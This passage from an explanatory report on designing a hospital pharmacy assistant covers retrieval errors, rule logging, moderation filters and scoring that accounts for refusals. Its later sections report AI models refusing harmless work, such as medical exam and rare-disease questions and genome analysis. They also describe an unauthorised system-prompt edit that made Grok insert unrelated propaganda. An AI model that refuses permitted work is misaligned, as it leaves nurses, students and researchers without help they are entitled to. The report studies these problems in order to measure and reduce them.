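These percentages are out of date, and they don't measure how often lawyers met errors in daily work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. In a newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions. Three specialist legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. All four did better overall than a group of lawyers working without AI. The test did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out,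 so it can't show whether Lexis and Westlaw had improved.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did test those two companies' tools, but on a different task, surveying unemployment insurance law across US states. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis's 64%, both worse than a standard RAG system.

Even strong models score lower under strict grading. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models tools for searching the web and case law. They counted an answer as correct only if it met every required criterion and its citations passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the 413 questions correctly. A lawyer who relies on an answer in court needs something close to this standard.

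### Outdated documents and missed passages

An outdated document is dangerous because it looks like a good source. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The search had found the right case, but the model did not account for its effect on the rule.

*RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking every new document for its date, for duplicates and for contradictions with the rest of the collection. Software can flag two passages that seem to disagree, but a pharmacist may have to decide which is right. The paper also recommends archiving old versions. Dzenuska and Rudzajs want authors to overwrite an article when its subject changes, ideally on the same day, and to use storage that supports version control. The hospital needs both prompt updates and an archive of old versions. The assistant should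 search only the current protocol, but if a patient was harmed in March, investigators will want to read the protocol that was in force then.

A search can also miss passages that are in the collection. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different idea with a similar name. Sometimes it takes expert reasoning to know what to search for. One exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The real issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI searched for motions to dismiss and found material on bankruptcy and patents. Similarly, a nurse who asks why a patient is confused may not know that the useful passage is about a drug's side effects.

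A restricted collection can miss the newest material. In the tests by Vals AI, ChatGPT beat the specialist tools on sources in only one category, questions that required the most recent guidance.

### Answers that ignore the passage

Even when given the right passage, a model may rely on what it learned in training. Ask Practical Law AI stated that US courts still applied an abortion law standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles, all of which discussed the change, and one had the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Magesh and colleagues note that a model may have seen far more text supporting the general rule than the exception in the retrieved passage. A hospital whose local dose differs from the national one should test for this by asking questions to which the protocol and the textbooks give different answers.

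Errors of this kind can be hard to spot in an otherwise good answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared eight systems and found that most hallucinations were isolated unsupported claims. Systems built on a small Llama 3 model hallucinated in up to nearly half of their responses. The most reliable system used GPT-5 with simple word matching.

### Citations that do not support the claim

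A citation can point to a real document that doesn't support the claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. The tool cited a real case that another judge had decided. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases because the link works, so the user has to read the source to find them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source must support the particular claim, for the right jurisdiction and date. Similarly, a source about medicines would need to support the claim for the right patient group, route and version of the protocol.

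Hiding doubtful sources can make errors harder to notice. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case, so users got the outdated claim without any warning. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number that was growing each year. Many of these citations probably came from general chatbots, but the output of specialist tools also needs checking. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted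 taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Automatic checking helps only partly. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, taking about 15 steps per excerpt. However, its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. A pharmacy could use such a checker to choose which answers a pharmacist reads first, but not to approve answers.

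### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A search cannot find tacit knowledge, nor can it find facts that a pharmacist could easily state but nobody has recorded. For example, the pharmacists may all know that one ward regularly confuses two similar boxes, although nobody has written this in a protocol.

Xu and colleagues suggest letting the system send an expert a question while it prepares an answer and treat the reply as another source. The hospital could save useful replies in the collection after a second pharmacist reviews them. A reply about one patient may be wrong for another, so the hospital should record when each reply applies.

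### What to record about retrieval

A file name and an upload date aren't enough to explain why the assistant gave a particular answer. The pharmacy's record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Collection version | Version 14, in use since 2 November 2026 |
| Selection rule | Current formulary and approved protocols; no drafts or manufacturers' leaflets |
| Curator | The responsible pharmacist's name and specialty |
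| Review date | Enoxaparin protocol reviewed 9 March 2026; next review due March 2027 |
| Search settings | Passages split at headings; word matching and search by meaning; best five passages kept |
| Passages used for this answer | Enoxaparin protocol, version 3, sections 2 and 3 |

The selection rule should cover exclusions too. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the pharmacists rejected a document or never considered it.

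The last item requires a retrieval log, which the software adds to each time it answers a question. The log should contain the question, the time, the model and collection versions, the passages the search returned, in order, and the passages the model received and cited. The hospital can't reliably reconstruct this later because, as Xu and colleagues note, the same question may return different passages on another run. Nurses' questions may include details about patients, so the hospital also has to limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the entries.

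A pharmacist can use the log to trace a wrong answer to a missing document, a failed search or a model that misused the right passage. The log should also include questions for which the search found nothing useful, so that the curator knows which documents to add.

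## Business rules and system instructions

With retrieval, the pharmacy supplies the right protocol and relies on the model to use it, but some knowledge is too important for that. If the hospital has approved a dose of a medicine for children, the pharmacists don't want the model to weigh it against what it learned in training. They can write an instruction that tells the model to use the approved dose, or have a programmer write software that inserts the dose without involving the model.

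### From text to code

An organisation can record its knowledge in the system around a model in several forms. The table orders them from text that the model may never read to cases that the model doesn't answer. An agent, in the first row, is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps.

| Form | What people write | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skill file | A reusable procedure, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent opens when a task calls for it | The agent may not open the file, or may not follow it |
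| System instructions | Text that the model receives before every question | The model may not follow them |
| Required template | Fields that every answer must contain, such as dose, route and source | Software can reject an empty field but may accept a wrong entry |
| Routing rule | A condition that determines where a question goes | The software may misclassify the question, especially if a model does the sorting |
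| Calculation in code | A formula or a table of approved values | The code may receive the wrong figures |
| Handover | A condition under which a person answers | The person may be busy or mistaken |

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that how a rule is implemented should depend on how strictly it must hold. The paper distinguishes hard constraints, which the system must always satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions. A written instruction is often enough for a soft constraint, such as a preference for short answers. A hard constraint may need software that enforces it, a separate check on the answer, or both.

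### One question about a child's dose

Suppose a nurse types, "How much paracetamol syrup for a 4 year old, 16 kilos?" The assistant might handle the question like this:

1. The model fills in a form: paracetamol, by mouth, 4 years old, 16 kg.
2. A routing rule sends every dosing question about a patient under 18 to the dosing software.
3. The software checks the form. If the weight is missing, it asks the nurse. If the medicine isn't in the approved table, or the weight is implausible for the child's age, it passes the question to the pharmacist on duty.
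4. The approved table gives 15 mg per kilogram for each dose, so the software calculates 16 × 15 = 240 mg.
5. The ward's syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml, so the software converts the dose to 240 ÷ 120 × 5 = 10 ml.
6. The software puts the weight, the dose, the volume and the table's limits on repeat doses into a fixed template. The model adds an opening sentence, and the software rejects that sentence if it contains a number.

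The nurse gets a correct answer, but the model supplied little of it:

| Part of the answer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Recognising the medicine, route, age and weight in the nurse's wording | The model |
| Answering instead of handing over | The routing rule and the checks |
| 15 mg per kilogram, and the limits on repeat doses | The pharmacists' table |
| 240 mg and 10 ml | The code |
| The opening sentence | The model |

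Any other model that filled in the form correctly would produce the same dose.

The model can't override the calculation, but it can enter the wrong weight. If it enters 61 kg instead of 16 kg, the software calculates 915 mg, nearly four times the right dose. The check in step 3 should catch that error, because hardly any four-year-old weighs 61 kg. It would miss an entry of 19 kg, so the template repeats the weight for the nurse to see.

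If the question goes to the pharmacist, the software should send the completed form and the reason for the handover with it. The assistant should also make clear to the nurse that a person is answering.

### The Siemens study

In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) tested this mixture of code and instructions at Siemens, where most of them work. Engineers there use software to try out many versions of a design, such as a car battery, and plot the results to choose one, but few know which plot will show what matters.

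The researchers interviewed two experts for 60 to 90 minutes each. The expert in the simulation software explained that an engineer should first check whether the results have converged, meaning that the software is no longer finding better designs. The expert in data visualisation gave rules for drawing plots. For example, a history plot, which shows how results change during the run, should include the best design and no more than two variables, with dashed lines for anything that hasn't converged.

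The team wrote the convergence check as Python functions, which produce a report for the model, and put the drawing rules into the system instructions. A classifier sorts each request and runs the matching script, and retrieval supplies manuals and code examples. The model then writes the code that draws the plot. The expert could state the drawing rules in an interview, so they were explicit knowledge that nobody had built into the system, although the paper describes them as tacit.

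For the baseline, the researchers used a language model with retrieval only. Twelve evaluators, from a simulation expert with 20 years' experience to an economist with one year of Python, rated the output of both systems from 0 to 3 in five scenarios:

| Scenario | Full system | Retrieval only | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car battery, parallel plot (many variables side by side) | 2.75 | 0.75 | 267% |
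| Car battery, relation plot (one variable against another) | 2.00 | 1.17 | 71% |
| Car battery, history plot | 2.75 | 0.50 | 450% |
| Electric motor, history plot | 3.00 | 0.42 | 614% |
| Suspension arm, relation plot | 2.50 | 1.42 | 76% |
| Average | 2.60 | 0.85 | 206% |

The 206% improvement is large partly because the scale starts at zero. On a scale from 1 to 4, the same judgements would have given averages of 3.60 and 1.85, an improvement of 95%. The gap of 1.75 points on a scale from 0 to 3 is a better summary, and it is still large.

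Both systems had retrieval, so something else must explain the gain. The baseline lacked the classifier, the coded rules and the drawing instructions, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Ulan uulu and colleagues mention that neither code nor instructions worked well enough alone in early tests, but they give no scores. In one history plot, the baseline drew 14 parameters on an axis so long that the lines were useless. A one-sentence instruction to plot at most two might have fixed much of that. To separate their effects, the team would have had to test retrieval with only the instructions and retrieval with only the coded rules. Testing all the rules without retrieval would have shown what retrieval contributed.

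The test also favoured the rules. The researchers collected more rules for three types of plot after seeing faults in early plots, and all five scenarios used those types. They chose the five from a larger set of tests and don't mention hiding from the evaluators which system produced each plot. The study is therefore good evidence that experts' rules can fix faults the experts know about, but weak evidence about other kinds of plot.

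The researchers call the results "expert-level", though they concede that a human expert's relation plot gave more insight than the system's. But the system's history plot correctly showed which results had converged, because the system had the rule for this, whereas an engineer who drew the plot by hand used solid lines throughout.

### Skill files written by experts

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how much written procedures help. Agents attempted 87 tasks, such as analysing laboratory data or detecting a network intrusion, with and without skill files prepared by people who knew the field. Programs checked the results. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the average pass rate was 33.9% without the files and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

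In three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agents write their own skill files before starting. These agents' pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than those of agents with no skill files. Some of the files presented errors as fact, which suggests that human knowledge mattered. But the agents also failed to open some of their files, and writing the files took effort away from the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between human and machine knowledge.

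Skill files often helped less when they were longer or more numerous. Pass rates rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three files, but by 10 on tasks with four or more. Files of compact or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. The smaller gains may arise because tasks that need many long files are harder, but Li and colleagues also found that skill files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In some cases an expert had prescribed an elaborate procedure where the agent's own simpler method worked better.

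*ORAgentBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in planning and scheduling problems. Skill files written by domain experts raised the pass rate by about 4 points on hard tasks but lowered it by about 3 points on easy and medium ones.

A model also has to be capable enough to follow written instructions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, studied 103 tasks on which human-written skill files raised the scores of the strongest models by 29.2 points on average but those of weak models by only 1.2. They picked these tasks from 607 because the files helped stronger models more, so the size of the gap partly reflects that selection. In 86% of their failed runs, the weak models broke a requirement written in the skill file. When a strong model reworded the files to prevent common failures, the weak models' average score rose from 0.29 to 0.39 out of 1.

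A hospital that switches to a cheaper model should retest its written rules, even if the rules haven't changed. It should keep in code any dose that must be right.

### Turning professional judgement into rules

The Siemens experts could state their rules when asked. Xu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe three projects in which professionals had never fully spelled out some of their rules.

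The researchers developing a tool that marks practice exams regularly talked with teachers and tutors and visited schools to see how they awarded marks. They collected official definitions of words such as "analyse" and "explain", along with descriptions of each level of performance. The tool uses these to write marking criteria for each question, then checks the criteria against official assessment principles. Some judgements remained hard to capture, such as how many technical terms a paragraph should contain if the student understands the subject.

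The team interviewed clinicians and sat in on their meetings to build a system that drafts care plans for people with chronic diseases. The team had an agent draft plans, compared them with plans clinicians had approved, and saved the process that produced the closest matches as a skill file. The agent also had to show what supported each item in a plan, such as the patient's record or a guideline, so clinicians could check its reasoning.

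The third project was for an audit office that assesses which of 128 local councils are at risk of financial distress. A first model, built partly on the auditors' past assessments, exposed inconsistencies in those assessments. When the auditors investigated, they realised they had been mixing up whether a council might soon run out of cash with whether its finances were sustainable in the long term. They then wrote new criteria that separated the two.

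MYCIN's developers had refined their rules in much the same way. The pharmacy could show its pharmacists a batch of draft answers, ask what they would change and why, and turn their reasons into rules. How much this improves a system is less clear. Xu and colleagues report that the second model agreed better with the auditors but give no figures, and the auditors had changed their criteria by then.

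### Conflicting, overfitted and outdated rules

As rules accumulate, they begin to contradict each other. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests to its programming agent, Claude Code, that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicts were between system instructions, skill files and what users had typed. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reason more to do so. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a test in which skill files that conflicted with a software project made the results worse.

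Many conflicts come from rules that are nearly always right. In an interview published by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team described instructions that were right 90% of the time but wrong otherwise (Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). One required the model to always verify changes to a user interface, even when the user wanted a quick fix to some wording. The pharmacy could have the same problem with rules written in code. If one rule sends children's doses to the approved table and another sends patients with kidney disease to a specialist, someone has to decide how to handle a child with kidney disease.

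Rules can also fit the test too closely. Suppose a pharmacist sees that the assistant got one of the 200 test questions wrong and writes a rule for that medicine. The score rises by half a percentage point, but the assistant may be no better at anything else. To guard against this, Li and colleagues required contributors to write skill files independently of the test and rejected files that contained expected outputs or task-specific numbers.

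Better models can make rules unnecessary or even harmful. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, it replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Anthropic's team said in an interview with Willison that older models still receive the full instructions.

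Much of what Anthropic removed was instructions for work the model could already do, and the company still recommends skill files for knowledge particular to a team or product. Its experience therefore doesn't show that a hospital can delete 80% of its rules. A better model may no longer need an instruction to be brief, but the hospital still has to specify which doses it has approved.

### Unannounced changes and published instructions

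A small change in the wording of system instructions can affect every answer, and users may not know about it. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the limits on 20 April, as it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two other changes had caused problems in the same period, so the limits account for only some of the complaints.

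The chatbot Grok failed more seriously in May 2025, when it began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system instructions that had bypassed review. The company promised to publish the instructions on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI also announced a round-the-clock team to monitor for such incidents, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

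Publishing the instructions didn't make every change visible. When Grok produced antisemitic answers that July, xAI blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison looked for the line in the published history, but it wasn't there.

Most large developers publish less than xAI promised. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing system instructions, but found none from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their frontier systems. The instructions for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, are public, though, because the company released the agent's code, as Gizmodo reported in *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, according to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).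 It covers the company's chat products but leaves out descriptions of the model's tools. A hospital that connects its own software to a model writes its own instructions, so readers can't use the archive to explain the answers the hospital's assistant gives.

Published instructions can show that a model didn't learn something in training. Claude Opus 5's instructions say that Anthropic suspended two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored them on 1 July. In a passage Willison quotes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, they also say that the model knows about this "only from this notice".

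### A log for every rule

The pharmacy needs a record that lets someone reconstruct which rules were in force on a given day and what they did. The entry for the children's dosing rule might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule text | "For patients under 18, take the dose from the approved table. If the checks fail or the table has no entry, ask the pharmacist on duty." A copy of the code and the table goes with it. |
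| Owner | The senior children's pharmacist, who approves every change |
| Reason | In a trial, the model sometimes gave adult doses for children |
| Version | Version 4, in use since 12 October 2026, with the version of the model used to test it |
| Times fired in November 2026 | 310 questions: 262 answered from the table, 48 sent to the pharmacist |

The owner should be a named person with the power to refuse a change. The Claude Code team has such an owner, and nobody there can change the system instructions without that person's approval.

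People writing a rule can easily leave out the reason because it seems obvious at the time. OpenAI's instructions for Codex forbid talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons, which looks absurd without an explanation. OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had mentioned such creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Someone who knows this can test whether a new model still does it and delete the rule if it doesn't.

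It is simple to count how often a rule fires when the rule is code. A rule that never fires may be unnecessary or broken, and a sudden rise in handovers may mean that someone has deleted an entry from the dose table. For skill files, the software can count how often an agent opens each one, as Li and colleagues did. System instructions apply to every question, so there is no point in counting how often they are used. The pharmacists would have to read a sample of answers and record how often the model followed each instruction.

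## Content moderation and its effect on measured accuracy

Business rules cover cases that someone could describe in advance, but a moderation filter also has to handle wording that nobody anticipated, so developers usually train it on examples that people have labelled. Blocking questions or answers changes which answers count in a test, so measured accuracy can rise even though the system has learned nothing.

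### From a written policy to a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy wants a filter that blocks requests for lethal doses and answers that could harm a patient. People shape it in four steps:

1. Policy writers define the categories. For example, they have to decide whether a nurse treating an overdose may ask how much paracetamol is fatal.
2. Annotators apply the categories to sample questions and answers, some of which may be distressing to read.
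3. A developer trains a classifier on the labels. For each new text, it gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to belong to each category.
4. Someone sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it.

If a harmless question scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.9 lets it through and a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless blocks the hospital will accept for each harmful answer blocked.

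The labels may depend on a threshold too. In the test for *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of Polish-language classifiers, a text counts as self-harm only if at least 60% of annotators chose that label. If the classifier flags a text that 55% of them considered self-harm, that counts as a false alarm.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives three reasons why annotators disagree: they misapply the task, the policy is ambiguous, or their values differ. Training and clearer wording help with the first two, but the department has to settle differences in values.

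### Training data, learned refusals and filters in use

Developers can apply this kind of judgement at three points:

| | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes material before the model learns from it | Train the model again with the material included |
| Refusal learned in training | The model itself declines to answer | Train the model further |
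| Filter in use | Separate software blocks a question or an answer | Change the threshold or switch the filter off |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic used classification, among other methods, to clean the training data. The two products have identical parameters, but Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has stricter filters for biology and cybersecurity. The model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, whereas the filters deliberately block some harmless uses as a safety margin. A test of the model alone would therefore be a poor measure of how often Fable 5.1's users are refused.

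### OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. The policy had five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Subcategories separated degrees of severity and listed exceptions, such as medical and sex education material. The team met regularly to review cases on which annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions.

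Harmful texts were rare, which made the annotators' work hard to check. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator who labelled everything harmless would have agreed with an auditor almost every time. The auditors therefore concentrated on texts that annotators had labelled as undesired or that the classifier scored as likely to be undesired. The team chose training examples in a similar way, and about 40% of them belonged to at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random.

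The classifier still learned some false associations. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 synthetic examples, many of which paired the same negative phrases with both groups of people and objects such as a black blanket. The score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, but some of the bias remained.

Markov and colleagues also compared their OpenAI classifier with Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation tool. Their classifier did better on texts labelled under OpenAI's policy, and Perspective did better on most categories of Jigsaw's own data. A filter's measured accuracy therefore shows how well it applies a particular policy, and a hospital that buys a filter should test it on texts labelled by its own pharmacists.

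### Filters that read the policy

Some newer classifiers read the policy each time they judge a text, so an organisation can change the policy without labelling thousands of examples again. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one scored 82.9% on the 2022 test data, using a measure that combines misses and false alarms. In a harder test that applied several policies to each text at once, it got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool.

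OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a general model. One reason may be that a general model applies its own standard of harm. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), models blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures, even though the written criterion allowed such requests. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared a Claude Sonnet model's judgments with existing labels on comments under news articles. When the researchers set the model to flag the same share of comments as the labels did, it flagged only 38% of the comments labelled toxic.

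Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each response. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Suppose a filter had the same 78% and 1% rates for self-harm, and 400 of every million prompts were about self-harm, the proportion OpenAI found in 2022. Out of a million prompts, the filter would catch 312 of the 400 and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Anthropic uses its system to monitor for misuse, where a false alarm takes some time to review. A filter that blocked every prompt it flagged would do much more harm to ordinary users.

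### How withholding answers raises the score

Suppose the hospital tests a version of its assistant that has no filter yet. (This isn't the version from the retrieval example.) It answers all 200 test questions and gets 148 right. The hospital then adds a filter trained on pharmacists' labels of answers that could harm a patient. The filter withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong and 10 right. The last column shows what might happen if the hospital lowered the threshold and withheld 20 more, 4 wrong and 16 right:

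| | No filter | Filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Right answers | 148 | 138 | 122 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 22 | 18 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 74% | 86% | 87% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 74% | 69% | 61% |

Coverage connects the last two rows:

right answers as a share of all questions = coverage × accuracy among answered questions

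With the first filter, accuracy over all questions is 0.80 × 0.8625 = 0.69. Nurses now get ten fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. A hospital therefore has to report accuracy together with coverage, because the 86% alone would make the assistant seem 12 points better and the 69% alone would make it seem worse.

The filter withheld 40 answers, including 30 of the 52 wrong ones and only 10 of the 148 right ones. Withholding 40 at random would have removed about 10 wrong answers and left accuracy among the rest at about 74%, so the pharmacists' labels evidently contained useful knowledge about which answers to distrust. That knowledge helps the assistant decide when to withhold an answer, but it doesn't help it answer the 40 questions.

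Whether the trade is worth making depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the hospital, a wrong one costs w points, and a withheld one is worth nothing. The first filter changes the total by

30w − 10

so it is worthwhile if w is more than 1/3. For advice about doses, where a mistake can injure someone, that is an easy test to pass. Lowering the threshold further changes the total by 4w − 16, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. Accuracy among answered questions rises in both cases, so it can't tell the hospital where to stop.

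The harm from withholding an answer depends on whether the nurse can get it elsewhere. If a pharmacist answers within minutes, the nurse loses little. If nobody is on duty at night and the nurse has to guess, a refusal may do more harm than an answer with a small error. The hospital might therefore choose different thresholds for questions about urgent treatment and about storage.

### A medical test with and without the refusals

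Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how much measured accuracy can depend on whether the score counts refused questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. It refused 222 and answered 36 wrongly, so its accuracy was 79.7% on all questions but 96.6% on those it answered. Three other models, which refused almost nothing, scored between 94.3% and 96.0%.

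Excluding refusals can inflate a model's measured accuracy if it refuses the hardest questions. That was probably not the case here, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Only 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 179 questions that the other models all answered correctly. Still, nobody knows how Fable 5 would have answered the 222 questions it refused. If it had got them all right, its accuracy would have been 97.2%.

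As a third option, other evaluators could let another model answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI's score for GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, was 93.18% with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first figure is useful to a customer who has set up the same fallback, but it measures the combined performance of two models.

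An overall average can hide the effect of content moderation on accuracy. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that other models assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench test. Counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, but lowered Vals AI's overall index by only about one point.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between versions of the same model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) dropped refusals before calculating accuracy on medical exam questions. One Llama model refused 633 times in its original form, 50 times after training to sound warmer and 710 times after training to sound colder. The three accuracy figures therefore cover somewhat different sets of questions. To compare two versions fairly, the pharmacy could also score them on only the questions both answered.

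### Needless refusals

Over-refusal occurs when a system rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Pharmacists routinely use alarming words such as "lethal", "overdose" and "poisoning" in their work.

Fable 5's refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. In the study by Okonkwo and colleagues, 92.3% of the refused exam questions came from the exam's basic science section, which includes pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. On a separate test of rare diseases, the model refused 99.4% of cases, many of them inherited metabolic disorders in children. At launch, Anthropic had said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 99.4% and 5% figures can both be right because most sessions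 have nothing to do with biology, which also makes the average of little use to a pharmacy.

Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't determine which safeguard caused the refusals, and Anthropic has since changed its biology classifier. In the weeks before it announced the update on 7 August 2026, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology questions passed to a weaker model. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so it is hard to judge whether the classifier now misses more of them.

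Some needless refusals remained in the next version. The biology software company LatchBio found in September that Fable 5.1 refused some ordinary analysis of the human genome, such as studying how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs, but never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice.

Filters and models that raise few false alarms may miss more harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a small Llama model used as a moderator wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while a small OLMo model wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. But this trade-off varies between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that cares for patients. They refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Across the models, the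 rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of obeying harmful instructions (−0.10). A hospital that gets too many false alarms can therefore look for a better classifier before it raises the threshold and misses more harmful content.

### When a refusal is the right answer

Some refusals should count as successes. If someone asks the assistant how to poison a relative without detection, no answer is useful enough to justify giving it, so a score that treats the refusal as a failure rewards the wrong behaviour.

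Anthropic makes a similar argument for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Helping someone develop a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone else. In terms of the pharmacy's formula, w is so large that even a crude filter is worthwhile. The argument is strong for questions about growing dangerous viruses but much weaker for routine exam questions, where a wrong block hurts a student or doctor and a wrong answer could harm only a patient or the student's grade.

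A test can credit good refusals only if it includes questions that the system should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 such prompts to its 141 questions about biological research and sets the expected refusal rate for a well-behaved model on these prompts at 95% or higher. Without them, a model that refuses nothing would look ideal on a count of needless refusals.

Ward staff might reasonably ask any of the pharmacy's 200 questions. The hospital can use them to measure how many correct answers the filter blocks and how many mistakes it stops, but not whether it blocks a request for a lethal dose. The hospital needs a separate set of questions for that, with its own score.

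### Dialects and languages

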